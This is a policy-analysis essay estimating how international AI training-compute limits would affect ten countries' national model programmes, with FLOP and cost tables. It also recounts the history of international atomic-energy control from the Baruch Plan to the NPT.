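Developers often publish the size of a model without saying how much computing its training took. The rule of thumb for scientific models, 6 × parameters × training tokens, also estimates this for national language models. The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters.

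Switzerland's Apertus allows a check on the rule because its developers published almost everything about it. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give their own estimate of 6.74×10^24, which is 7% higher. They also say that the main run took about 6 million chip-hours, and this gives a second check:

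utilisation = 6.74×10^24 ÷ (6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 31%

That is a normal figure for a large run, so the estimates are consistent. At a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $9 million to $18 million, not counting staff, experiments or time lost to failures.

France's Mistral Large 4 is harder to place. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives it 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion, while the company's later documentation (Mistral, 2026) gives 52 billion. Mistral does not seem to have published a token count, so the calculation has to assume one.

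| Assumed training tokens | Compute with 49 billion active parameters | Compute with 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 4.4×10^24 FLOP | 4.7×10^24 FLOP |
| 20 trillion | 5.9×10^24 FLOP | 6.2×10^24 FLOP |
| 30 trillion | 8.8×10^24 FLOP | 9.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 40 trillion | 1.2×10^25 FLOP | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |

The model would pass 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion training tokens on the lower parameter count and at 32 trillion on the higher one. The hardware suggests that its training compute was close to that threshold. According to Franzen, Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, though Gerke, in *Large 4*, puts the number at 3,800. Each chip can do about 2.5×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 15 to 35% utilisation, 4,000 of them would deliver between 8×10^24 and 1.8×10^25 FLOP in 60 days, though the true figure could be lower if they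 spent part of that time on experiments. A ban at 10^25 might therefore have stopped Mistral Large 4 or narrowly allowed it, but a ban at 10^24 would certainly have stopped it.

### Ten programmes

The table below uses 2026 figures where they exist and older announcements elsewhere. The money column mixes public budgets with private investment, so it shows the rough scale of each effort but can't be used to rank governments by spending.

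| Country | Money | Computing | Large model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $670 billion from the biggest technology companies (2026) | About 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing (2025) | Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP |
| China | State AI fund of 60 billion yuan (2025), plus company spending | About 15% of capacity in AI clusters (May 2025) | GLM-5.2 | 7×10^24, assuming 30 trillion tokens |
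| EU and France | €20 billion planned for EU "gigafactories" (2025); Mistral raised about $3.4 billion (2026) | Under 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing (2025) | Mistral Large 4 | 4×10^24 to 2×10^25 |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit (2025) | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | No comparable national model known | Not applicable |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won for its model project (2025) | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, apparently for each team (late 2026) | A.X K2 | 2×10^24 to 5×10^24, from chip time |
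| Japan | 10 trillion yen for AI and chips by 2030 (2024) | ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips | LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | 2×10^24 |
| India | About 104 billion rupees over five years (2024) | About 38,000 subsidised chips (2025) | Sarvam 105B | 7×10^23 |
| United Arab Emirates | Mostly state-linked companies | 5-gigawatt campus planned (2025) | Falcon 180B (2023) | 4×10^24 |
| Saudi Arabia | Mostly Humain, a company owned by the state investment fund | 1.9 gigawatts planned by 2030 | ALLaM 34B | 1×10^24 to 2×10^24, assuming 5 to 10 trillion tokens |
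| Switzerland | 20 million francs over four years | Alps, with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips | Apertus 70B | 6.7×10^24 |

China's training figure is probably the least reliable. Matsuoka (2026) says in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, but the token count is an assumption. Other Chinese developers may also have trained larger models without publishing the details. The Saudi figure also depends on an assumed token count, and the Indian figure assumes about 10 billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens.

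The Korean estimate is based on hardware. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion total parameters. The government's support in the first half of 2026 was 768 B200 chips. If SK Telecom had that many for 100 days at 15 to 35% utilisation, it could have done between 2.2×10^24 and 5.2×10^24 FLOP. The length of the run is a guess, and the company may also have used its own chips.

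Britain has no national model to lose yet. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, so the British government could not count on DeepMind's models as a national asset.

### How the losses shift with the line

The next table compares the lines with these models. Its last column shows how long Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, would take to reach each line if one run used all its chips at 31% utilisation. The cost range comes from the rental formula for pre-training.

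| Training limit | Countries whose listed model it would have stopped | Cost of a run at the limit | Time on Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | United States, China, France, South Korea, Japan, UAE, Switzerland, probably Saudi Arabia | $1.2 million to $5.6 million | 3.5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | United States, possibly France | $12 million to $56 million | 5 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | United States | $120 million to $560 million | Nearly a year |
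| 10^27 FLOP | None | $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion | 9.5 years |

American companies would lose the most money at every level, but the number of other governments that would have to cancel a project of their own depends on the level. At 10^24 FLOP, seven or eight of the ten countries would have lost their largest listed model. India's model would have needed approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

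The three models that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP are all American, but a limit at that level could soon constrain China too. Poleg, who maintains a dashboard based on Epoch AI's database, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Under the optimistic assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a Chinese developer would need about 12,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and large Chinese companies have more computing power than that.

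The limits on computing speed would affect more national programmes than the high training limits they accompany. *A Narrow Path* would let Switzerland train a model more than a hundred times larger than Apertus, but would ban computing above 10^19 FLOP per second. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has a peak speed of about 1.1×10^19, and Mistral's 4,000 training chips have a combined peak of about 1.0×10^19. If the ban covered everything in one data centre, Switzerland might have to split up Alps, which is also used for other sciences. The British and Japanese machines in the table would need licences.

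### What a high line closes for later

For most governments, a ban at 10^27 would remove only the option of training such a model later, and how much they lose depends on whether they could ever have used that option. Switzerland would need either 9.5 years or a far larger machine to reach the threshold. South Korea's whole model project has a budget of less than half a billion dollars, which is below the bottom of the cost range for one run. Matsuoka projects that the cost of a frontier run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, because developers will want more computing each year and memory chips have become so expensive. If he is right, fewer countries will be able to afford a frontier run even without an agreement.

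France might still be able to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. Mistral plans to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). At the ratio of chips to power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a gigawatt supports about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If Mistral used all of them for one training run at 30% utilisation, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, or sooner with newer chips. The company would also need the money to build the site, which would cost $38 billion at the rate assumed here. It raised $3.4 billion in September, less than a tenth of that, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms” any open-weight models* (2026).

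South Korea also wants to build larger models. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the government narrowed its project to three teams in August. One of them, the start-up Upstage, planned in January to grow its model from about 100 billion parameters to 300 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). The science ministry is discussing a separate scheme, which has no budget yet, to support a model at the very top level. A 10^24 limit would end the existing project, while a 10^27 limit would end only the most ambitious version of the new scheme.

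### Where the computing is

About three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was in the United States in May 2025 and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI. All other countries shared the remaining tenth, including traditional supercomputing powers such as Germany, Japan and France. These are the most recent country shares to hand, but they predate most of the construction of 2026. They also cover only the clusters that Epoch AI could identify, and probably miss more in China than in Europe because of secrecy.

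*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share in 2025 below 5% and identifies no publicly known major AI chip installation operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its gigafactories in June 2025, the month OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first chips. By December the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. A year after the Commission announced its programme, nobody had started building a gigafactory.

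Cluster performance is a better guide to who could train a large model than the number of data centres, which gives a different impression but counts a small server hall the same as a gigawatt campus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

A country also may not control the AI chips on its territory. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing, and an American company may own the chips in a Gulf or European data centre. The Emirates could host several gigawatts and still have little say over what runs there. A training ban might threaten such a country's rent from foreign tenants more than it threatens a national model.

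The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing. Apertus and Mistral Large 4 are national models in the sense that Swiss and French teams trained them in their own countries, but both teams needed American-designed chips from Asian factories.

### Economies that depend on AI construction

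A country can also lose from a line through its factories and builders. The $670 billion that the largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 equals about 2% of US economic output. The same kind of spending came to roughly $410 billion in 2025, which allows a crude estimate of its direct effect on growth:

contribution to growth = ($670 billion − $410 billion) ÷ $33.5 trillion = 0.8 percentage points

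This is too high as a measure of American production because most of the money goes on computing equipment, much of which the United States imports. If two-thirds of the extra spending went on imports, the contribution would fall to about 0.3 points. The import share is the weakest assumption. The estimate also includes some spending that takes place abroad, but leaves out what workers and suppliers spend from their AI income.

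Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes much besides AI, and his figure does not subtract imports. It also does not show that the economy would have stood still without AI, because, as Furman pointed out, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow without the boom.

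Taiwan depends on the boom more directly. Its economy grew by about 8.6% in 2025, the fastest rate in 15 years, as exports rose by about 35% on demand for AI servers and chips. AI contributed at most that 8.6%, since other exports and domestic spending also grew. South Korea's dependence is narrower. In January 2026 the governor of the Bank of Korea said the bank's 1.8% growth forecast for the year would be 1.4% without the information technology sector. The sector therefore accounts for about a fifth of expected growth, but it also sells chips for phones and ordinary computers.

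Korea's exposure has probably grown since then because its companies make much of the world's memory. Matsuoka estimates that memory now makes up 40 to 50% of an AI chip's materials cost, after contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

A training ban would leave these factories open, and operators would still need chips for inference, but cancelled or delayed orders would hurt chip makers. If the chips now doing frontier research moved to other work, they could meet two to three months of growth in demand, and a chip maker might lose orders for about that long. A ban that also made investors doubt the industry's growth would do more harm. In either case, a high line that stopped only American developers would worry Taiwan and South Korea, because those developers' suppliers buy so many chips from the two countries.

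### Whether sovereignty requires frontier training

How much a government loses under a ban also depends on why it needs a national programme. Some officials and companies believe a country must train models at or near the frontier, while others believe it can get most of the benefit by running and adapting open-weight models on computers it controls.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, give the strategic reason to want more than borrowed models. They think human-level AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and could shift economic and military power towards whoever has it. They estimate that European models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in capability. They warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic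 marginalisation. But their case rests on a forecast, and they recommend an official study of preparedness without calling for a European frontier model.

Lim Woo-hyung, who co-heads Korea's LG AI Research, told 안 and 서 that it had to make its model much larger for strategic reasons, because small models alone could hardly close the gap with the big technology companies. The Korean government also insists on training from scratch. It dropped Naver Cloud, once a favourite, because the company had built its entry by fine-tuning foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The rule builds domestic skills, but because of it the government has not tested whether an adapted foreign model would serve users better for less money.

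Foreign suppliers can also cut off access. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of launch, after someone found a way around its safeguards and an export control forced a shutdown for all users. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a backlash from industry and middle powers, which worried about relying on a service that others could switch off. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, says in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that some of his customers can't get enough access to closed models to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Lample has a commercial interest in saying this, since Mistral sells an alternative, but the Fable 5 shutdown shows that the risk is real.

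This risk is a good reason for a country to hold a model's parameters, but it can do that without training the model. Once it has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it away. Rhodium Group lists this among the main attractions of such models, along with low cost and the ability to run them on one's own computers. Mistral plans compressed versions of Large 4 that run on four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. Even the draft with the strictest chip rules sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Four B200s equal about nine H100s, so a hospital or ministry could run the smallest version on its own premises, but eight B200s would exceed the limit.

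Adaptation also makes economic sense. Matsuoka expects the cost of training an open model further to match the previous generation of frontier models to fall towards $5 million. By 2030 that would be several thousand times less than the cost of a new frontier run. These figures are projections from a scenario model, and they assume that somebody keeps publishing strong open models. Matsuoka argues that open models already handle the large majority of ordinary work. He also thinks that open weights are not enough for sovereignty and that a country needs to own and operate its own computers, because American law can reach data held by American cloud companies.

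China's example partly supports this view. Its government wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach over 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, which depends more on using models widely than on having the best one. Rhodium Group traces the strategy partly to American export controls, which limit how much computing Chinese developers can get. But the founder of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, told staff in July that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence. China has therefore pursued deployment without giving up frontier development, so its example can't show that deployment alone would satisfy a large power.

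The two sides could test their claims by checking how well cheaper models perform. Mistral published blind comparisons of code in which human graders preferred Large 4 to the leading Chinese open models but chose Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time. A customer with difficult programming work would lose some quality by relying on open models. The difference may not matter on routine tasks, but the comparisons did not measure this.

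South Korea and France have taken a middle course, training their own models well below the frontier. The best Korean model was 19 points behind the world leader on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026 and 16 points behind in August, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. That put South Korea third among countries, after the United States and China, with at most a few thousand government-supported chips. One index can't measure national capability, and the three-point gain is small, but a modest programme has at least not fallen further behind a fast-moving frontier.

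A ban that everyone obeyed would remove the main reason for frontier training, which is the fear that rivals will keep improving. But a low line would make it hard for countries that start behind to catch up, so a government that values equality with the United States might prefer a high line or none. Governments that rely on open models would keep the ones they have but might never get better ones.

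The draft by Scher and colleagues could also restrict adaptation, because it separately limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Mistral says that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, raised Large 4's score on a coding test from 28% to 41%. At 20% utilisation, about 110 of Mistral's chips would reach the limit in three weeks. Mistral has not said how many chips it used for this, but it trained the original model on roughly 35 times that number. A ministry teaching an open model its country's laws and language would stay far below the limit, but a company trying to make the model substantially more capable would probably reach it.

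## Why states rejected international ownership of atomic energy, 1946–1957

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own or run the most dangerous parts of atomic energy. Governments failed to agree, even though there was almost no civilian atomic business to lose. Security was a major reason, but some states also objected to losing control of an industry they expected to build later.

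### What states would have given up

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's division between dangerous and safe activities. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out what an International Atomic Development Authority would control.

The Authority would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", though Baruch left open the form of control over each kind of deposit. It would manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and own what those plants produced. Nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. With a licence, governments and companies could run research reactors and, "to some extent", power stations. The Authority would supply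 the fuel under a lease or similar arrangement, so a country that came to rely on atomic electricity would depend on an outside body for it.

Governments would also have lost the choice of where dangerous plants stood. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls for a "strategic balance" in the location of plants and stockpiles, and Baruch likewise wanted to spread them around the world. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. If plants were spread evenly, no country would get much of a head start over the others. But a government that wanted another plant for its own industry could have been refused because it already had its share.

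Mining raised a similar problem. In Atomic Archive's text of the report, the consultants asked which mines should operate if the world did not need the output of all of them. They believed the question had practical answers, but any answer would have left some countries with idle mines.

The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto that punishment.

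### The Soviet economic objection

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made his fullest economic argument to the Security Council on 5 March 1947. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, reports his argument that the control body would decide by majority, and that the Soviet Union could not count on the majority's goodwill. He said that unlimited control over atomic energy would let the body interfere without limit in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union therefore could not let it decide "the fate of its national economy". Gromyko added that international management, taken to its logical conclusion, would mean countries splitting the profits according to their shares.

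He was right about the majority. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved its first report, which drew largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with four abstentions. If the Authority's members had voted along the same lines, the Soviet Union would have lost any dispute about its own plants. This would have been a large loss of control for a planned economy, where the state decides which industries to build and where, even if atomic power turned out to be less useful than people hoped.

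In the 1948 Assembly debate, another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, raised legal, economic and strategic objections to international ownership. According to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand, his legal objection was that the plan denied the sovereignty of states, and his economic objection was that the control body "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". He proposed a quota system to distribute raw materials and atomic fuel fairly among countries, which he said could break the deadlock without international ownership.

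A quota might have met much of the economic objection, since a hostile majority would find it harder to withhold fuel that a treaty had already allotted. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary by the historian David Holloway on documents from Stalin's personal archive, lists a draft directive to the Soviet delegation from November 1948. The directive took the position that a quota was of no use unless atomic weapons were prohibited. A better economic offer alone would therefore probably not have won Soviet agreement.

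### The Soviet security objections

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it disagreed with the Soviet Union about when it should give them up. Gromyko's counter-proposal of 19 June 1946 would have banned the possession, production and use of atomic weapons before states considered how to make sure that everyone obeyed, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. In July he rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In March 1947 he still insisted that existing bombs be destroyed before any treaty was signed.

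The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and plants while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb at the time, and Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for such work.

The Soviet government also worried about inspection. Vyshinsky said it would give American commanders "a complete map of military objectives within the Soviet Union". The study for Congress quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the regime's greater fear was that foreigners would discover how weak the country was after the war. Western ignorance of Soviet conditions was an asset to the regime, and free access for inspectors would have ended it.

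The Soviet position on inspection changed. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to his superiors that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The IAEA Bulletin (2006) notes that the Soviet Union later accepted periodic international inspections but continued to reject international ownership and management, which it considered an unacceptable limit on sovereignty.

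This difference is some evidence that ownership was an obstacle in itself. But it doesn't separate the economic motive from the military one, because foreign managers who ran a plant every day would have seen much more than periodic inspectors. The periodic inspections were also narrower than the free access Baruch wanted, and Gromyko objected to unlimited access to all equipment and operations.

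Gromyko insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, should punish violators. Baruch wanted to remove the veto on punishment because he thought a country could make a bomb before a long debate had finished. The veto also mattered to the economic dispute. Without it, if the Authority refused permission for a plant and the Soviet government built it anyway, the same majority could have declared a violation and voted to punish it.

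### What decided the matter

Historians mostly attribute the failure to security concerns and mistrust. Holloway points out that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the plan and offer a reasoned alternative whether or not he wanted an agreement. Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He was writing forty years afterwards, but his account fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

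The American government was not ready to give up much either. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among senior officials that the United States could and should keep its monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need ten to twenty years to build a bomb. Officials who accepted his estimate had less reason to compromise, because they expected the American lead to last. In 1945 the government scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated three to four years, which was close to correct, since the first Soviet test came in 1949.

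Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure to agree on international control was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had grown increasingly distrustful of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have studied the Soviet side relatively little, and that this is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed.

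If several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, its rejection can't show how much each one mattered. Gromyko's argument about the national economy may have decided his government's position, or it may have been a respectable reason to give in public while the bomb programme went ahead. The economic objection is easier to judge from the positions of states that had no bomb programme to protect.

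### Producers of ore and American business

India's position is the most informative of these. In the 1948 debate, its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, proposed that the Assembly approve the majority plan "in substance". But India would not accept international ownership of the raw materials for atomic energy while other materials, such as oil, stayed in private hands without international control. Pandit argued that free inspection and control of production would be enough protection.

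India had large deposits of thorium, so international ownership of atomic materials would affect it directly. It had no veto to lose, and unlike the Soviet Union it accepted full inspection, so its objection was much more about fairness and control of its own resources. Thorium might become important later, but oil was already far more valuable, and India had some reason to ask why thorium should come under international ownership when oil would not.

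Canada, which mined uranium, took the opposite view. Its delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, said that states like Canada and the United States had the most to contribute to the plan, but believed that atomic energy would bring its full benefits only if countries developed it together. Owning ore therefore did not determine a government's position. Canada was also a close ally of the United States and could expect to be in the majority, so an international authority was much less threatening to it than to the Soviet Union. Hector McNeil, speaking for Britain, accepted that states would lose some sovereign rights and said that international cooperation involved this.

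The most concrete business complaints in the United States came from mining. According to the study for Congress, representatives of mining companies visited Baruch to argue against international ownership. One executive predicted that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage because of the different nationalities involved. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, thought international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also warned that a country would refuse to give up uranium produced as a by-product of a mining industry important to its economy.

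American manufacturers had longer-term hopes for atomic energy. Three of the five consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report came from General Electric, the chemical company Monsanto and the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. The report argued that private and national atomic development should expand outside the Authority, partly to keep the Authority from becoming bureaucratic and overcentralised. Baruch promised to interfere as little as possible with existing relations between companies and states.

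But these hopes gave manufacturers little reason to campaign over who should own the dangerous plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the American government owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies could not own power reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. An international authority would have replaced the government's monopoly, so the companies would have lost little immediately.

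### From ownership to inspection

The Commission stopped work in 1949, and by then the case for owning everything from the mine onwards was weakening. In 1946 experts knew of only a few rich sources of uranium, such as Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that uranium had turned out to be much more abundant by the 1950s, which made it unworkable to control all the mines. The Soviet Union and Britain also had bombs by the end of 1952, so an agreement could no longer prevent a second country from getting one.

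President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller arrangement in his Atoms for Peace speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States would share some of its nuclear knowledge with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Countries with fissile material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. States would own and run their own reactors. The agency would check that they did not use its help to make weapons.

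Eisenhower's proposal gave governments a different reason to join. Under the Baruch Plan, a country without a bomb would have handed over its ore and given up its right to build certain plants in return for safety and a share in a future industry. Under Eisenhower's proposal, it could receive fuel and technical help quite soon if it accepted inspection. But a country that needed no help could avoid the agency's inspectors, so the arrangement covered much less than Baruch's would have.

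Summerscales writes that the Soviet Union officially rejected Atoms for Peace as American propaganda. If so, it later softened its position. A record in the National Security Archive shows that twelve countries, including the Soviet Union and India, met in 1956 to settle a draft statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency, taking account of comments from 36 other governments. The Soviet Union, India, Australia and Czechoslovakia had reservations about parts of the draft, but all twelve delegations voted for the full text.

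### India and the surplus plutonium

The full conference on the statute met in New York that autumn, when atomic power was starting to become an industry. Britain opened Calder Hall, its first nuclear power station, in October, while the delegates were still meeting.

The worst dispute was about safeguards, the rules and inspections meant to keep civilian material out of weapons. A reactor that runs on uranium also produces plutonium, which engineers can separate from the used fuel and put into another reactor or a bomb. The twelve-nation draft would have let the agency authorise each use of the plutonium and other fissile by-products from projects it had helped.

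Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, objected strongly. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had presided over the large UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva the year before, according to NS Energy. His plans for India also depended on plutonium. India had little uranium but a lot of thorium, which can't start a chain reaction by itself. Bhabha wanted to build uranium reactors first, use their plutonium in a second set of reactors, and eventually turn thorium into fuel. An outside agency that could decide how India used its plutonium, or take away what India did not need immediately, could delay the second stage and everything after it.

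Bhabha told the conference that states had an "inalienable right" to produce and hold the fissile material their peaceful power programmes needed. He also argued that the safeguards were unequal. An advanced country could accept them on a project that received agency help, learn from it, and run its own uninspected parallel programme. A poorer country that depended on help for its whole programme would have all of it inspected. The countries with bombs would not have to put their military plants under safeguards.

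Under the compromise, according to an American report in the National Security Archive, the agency lost the power to authorise each use of by-product material. In return, the statute required countries that received help to deposit with the agency any of this material they did not need for research or for reactors already built or under construction. They could get it back when they had a permitted use for it.

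Suppose a country's agency-assisted reactors had produced 100 kilograms of plutonium. If it needed 20 for research and 50 for a reactor under construction, it could keep 70 under safeguards and would have to deposit the other 30. It could not keep plutonium for a second reactor that existed only in a ten-year plan. India had therefore secured fuel for the reactors it was building, but not the right to keep a stockpile for later stages of its programme.

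The American report calls the change slight and says the argument was mostly ideological. The change probably was slight for the United States, because the statute still prevented countries from building large stockpiles out of material from projects the agency had helped. It meant more to a country like India, because a government can plan around a known rule much more easily than around the chance that a foreign majority will refuse permission. After making the change, the delegates adopted the article without objection.

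Other governments also wanted to keep control of their atomic resources. According to American minutes published by ICAAD, apparently taken during the conference, Brazil had nationalised its atomic resources, and Brazilian officials hoped this would not affect their negotiations for an agreement with the United States. They evidently wanted both foreign help and national ownership, which was possible under the new arrangement but would have been very difficult under Baruch's plan.

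When the agency was founded in 1957, much of the detail was still unsettled. The British government told Parliament that April that the statute set out the scope of control, but that the agency would have to work out by agreement how to apply the safeguards (Hansard, 1957).

### How much future benefit mattered

India's behaviour is the best evidence that a state may resist giving up an industry it does not yet have. In 1948 it supported most of the majority plan but refused international ownership of ore that it could not yet use for power. In 1956 it fought over plutonium for reactors, most of which nobody had yet built. India wanted to keep an option that might become very valuable and did not want richer countries to decide when it could use that option. Commercial losses at the time explain almost none of its resistance.

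But even India's motives were probably mixed. Plutonium kept for power stations can also be used in weapons, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Bhabha could have wanted national control for electricity and also valued the military option it gave India. The Soviet case is harder to interpret. Stalin was already building a bomb, so he would probably have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it had guaranteed every power station he wanted.

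The size of the economic motive therefore remains uncertain, but it existed even though there was not yet an industry to protect. It was strong enough to make India oppose one part of a plan it otherwise supported, though Canada accepted international ownership with more at stake commercially. With AI, governments would have the same worries about sovereignty and future growth, and many also have existing businesses to protect.

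## Why states kept the right to enrich and reprocess, 1968–2026

The 1957 settlement left reactors under national control, with the IAEA inspecting the projects it helped, but did not determine who could make the fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing can both produce material for bombs, and since the 1970s the United States has tried to keep them from spreading to more countries. Most countries have never built either kind of plant and would probably lose money if they did, yet hardly any have made a binding promise not to.

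### How one plant can serve reactors and bombs

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going in an ordinary reactor. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, as the Arms Control Association (2026) notes in its analysis of the US–Saudi nuclear agreement.

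Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 150,000 SWU a year, while enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,500. A plant just large enough to supply one reactor could therefore make material for more than 25 bombs a year if its owner repurposed it. Centrifuges also fit into small or underground sites that are hard to find.

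A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract its plutonium. Inspectors can measure what enters and leaves an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but a government that expels them still has the plant.

### What Article IV permits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Bhabha had used the phrase "inalienable right" in 1956. The nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Negotiators added Article IV after other countries joined the talks, according to an Arms Control Association book review.

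Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. The law paper *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* argues that the drafters knew about both and left them out on purpose. Governments have disagreed ever since about what the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy covers.

Iran and many developing countries read the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as covering the whole fuel cycle, so long as inspectors can check that the work is peaceful. Some add that Article IV's promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information obliges suppliers to sell them the technology. The United States has long argued that the article includes no right to enrich or reprocess. Sokolski and Squassoni, two American critics of the broad reading, say that negotiators never agreed on a right to make nuclear fuel.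 They also argue that inspectors could not detect a diversion early enough to prevent a bomb.

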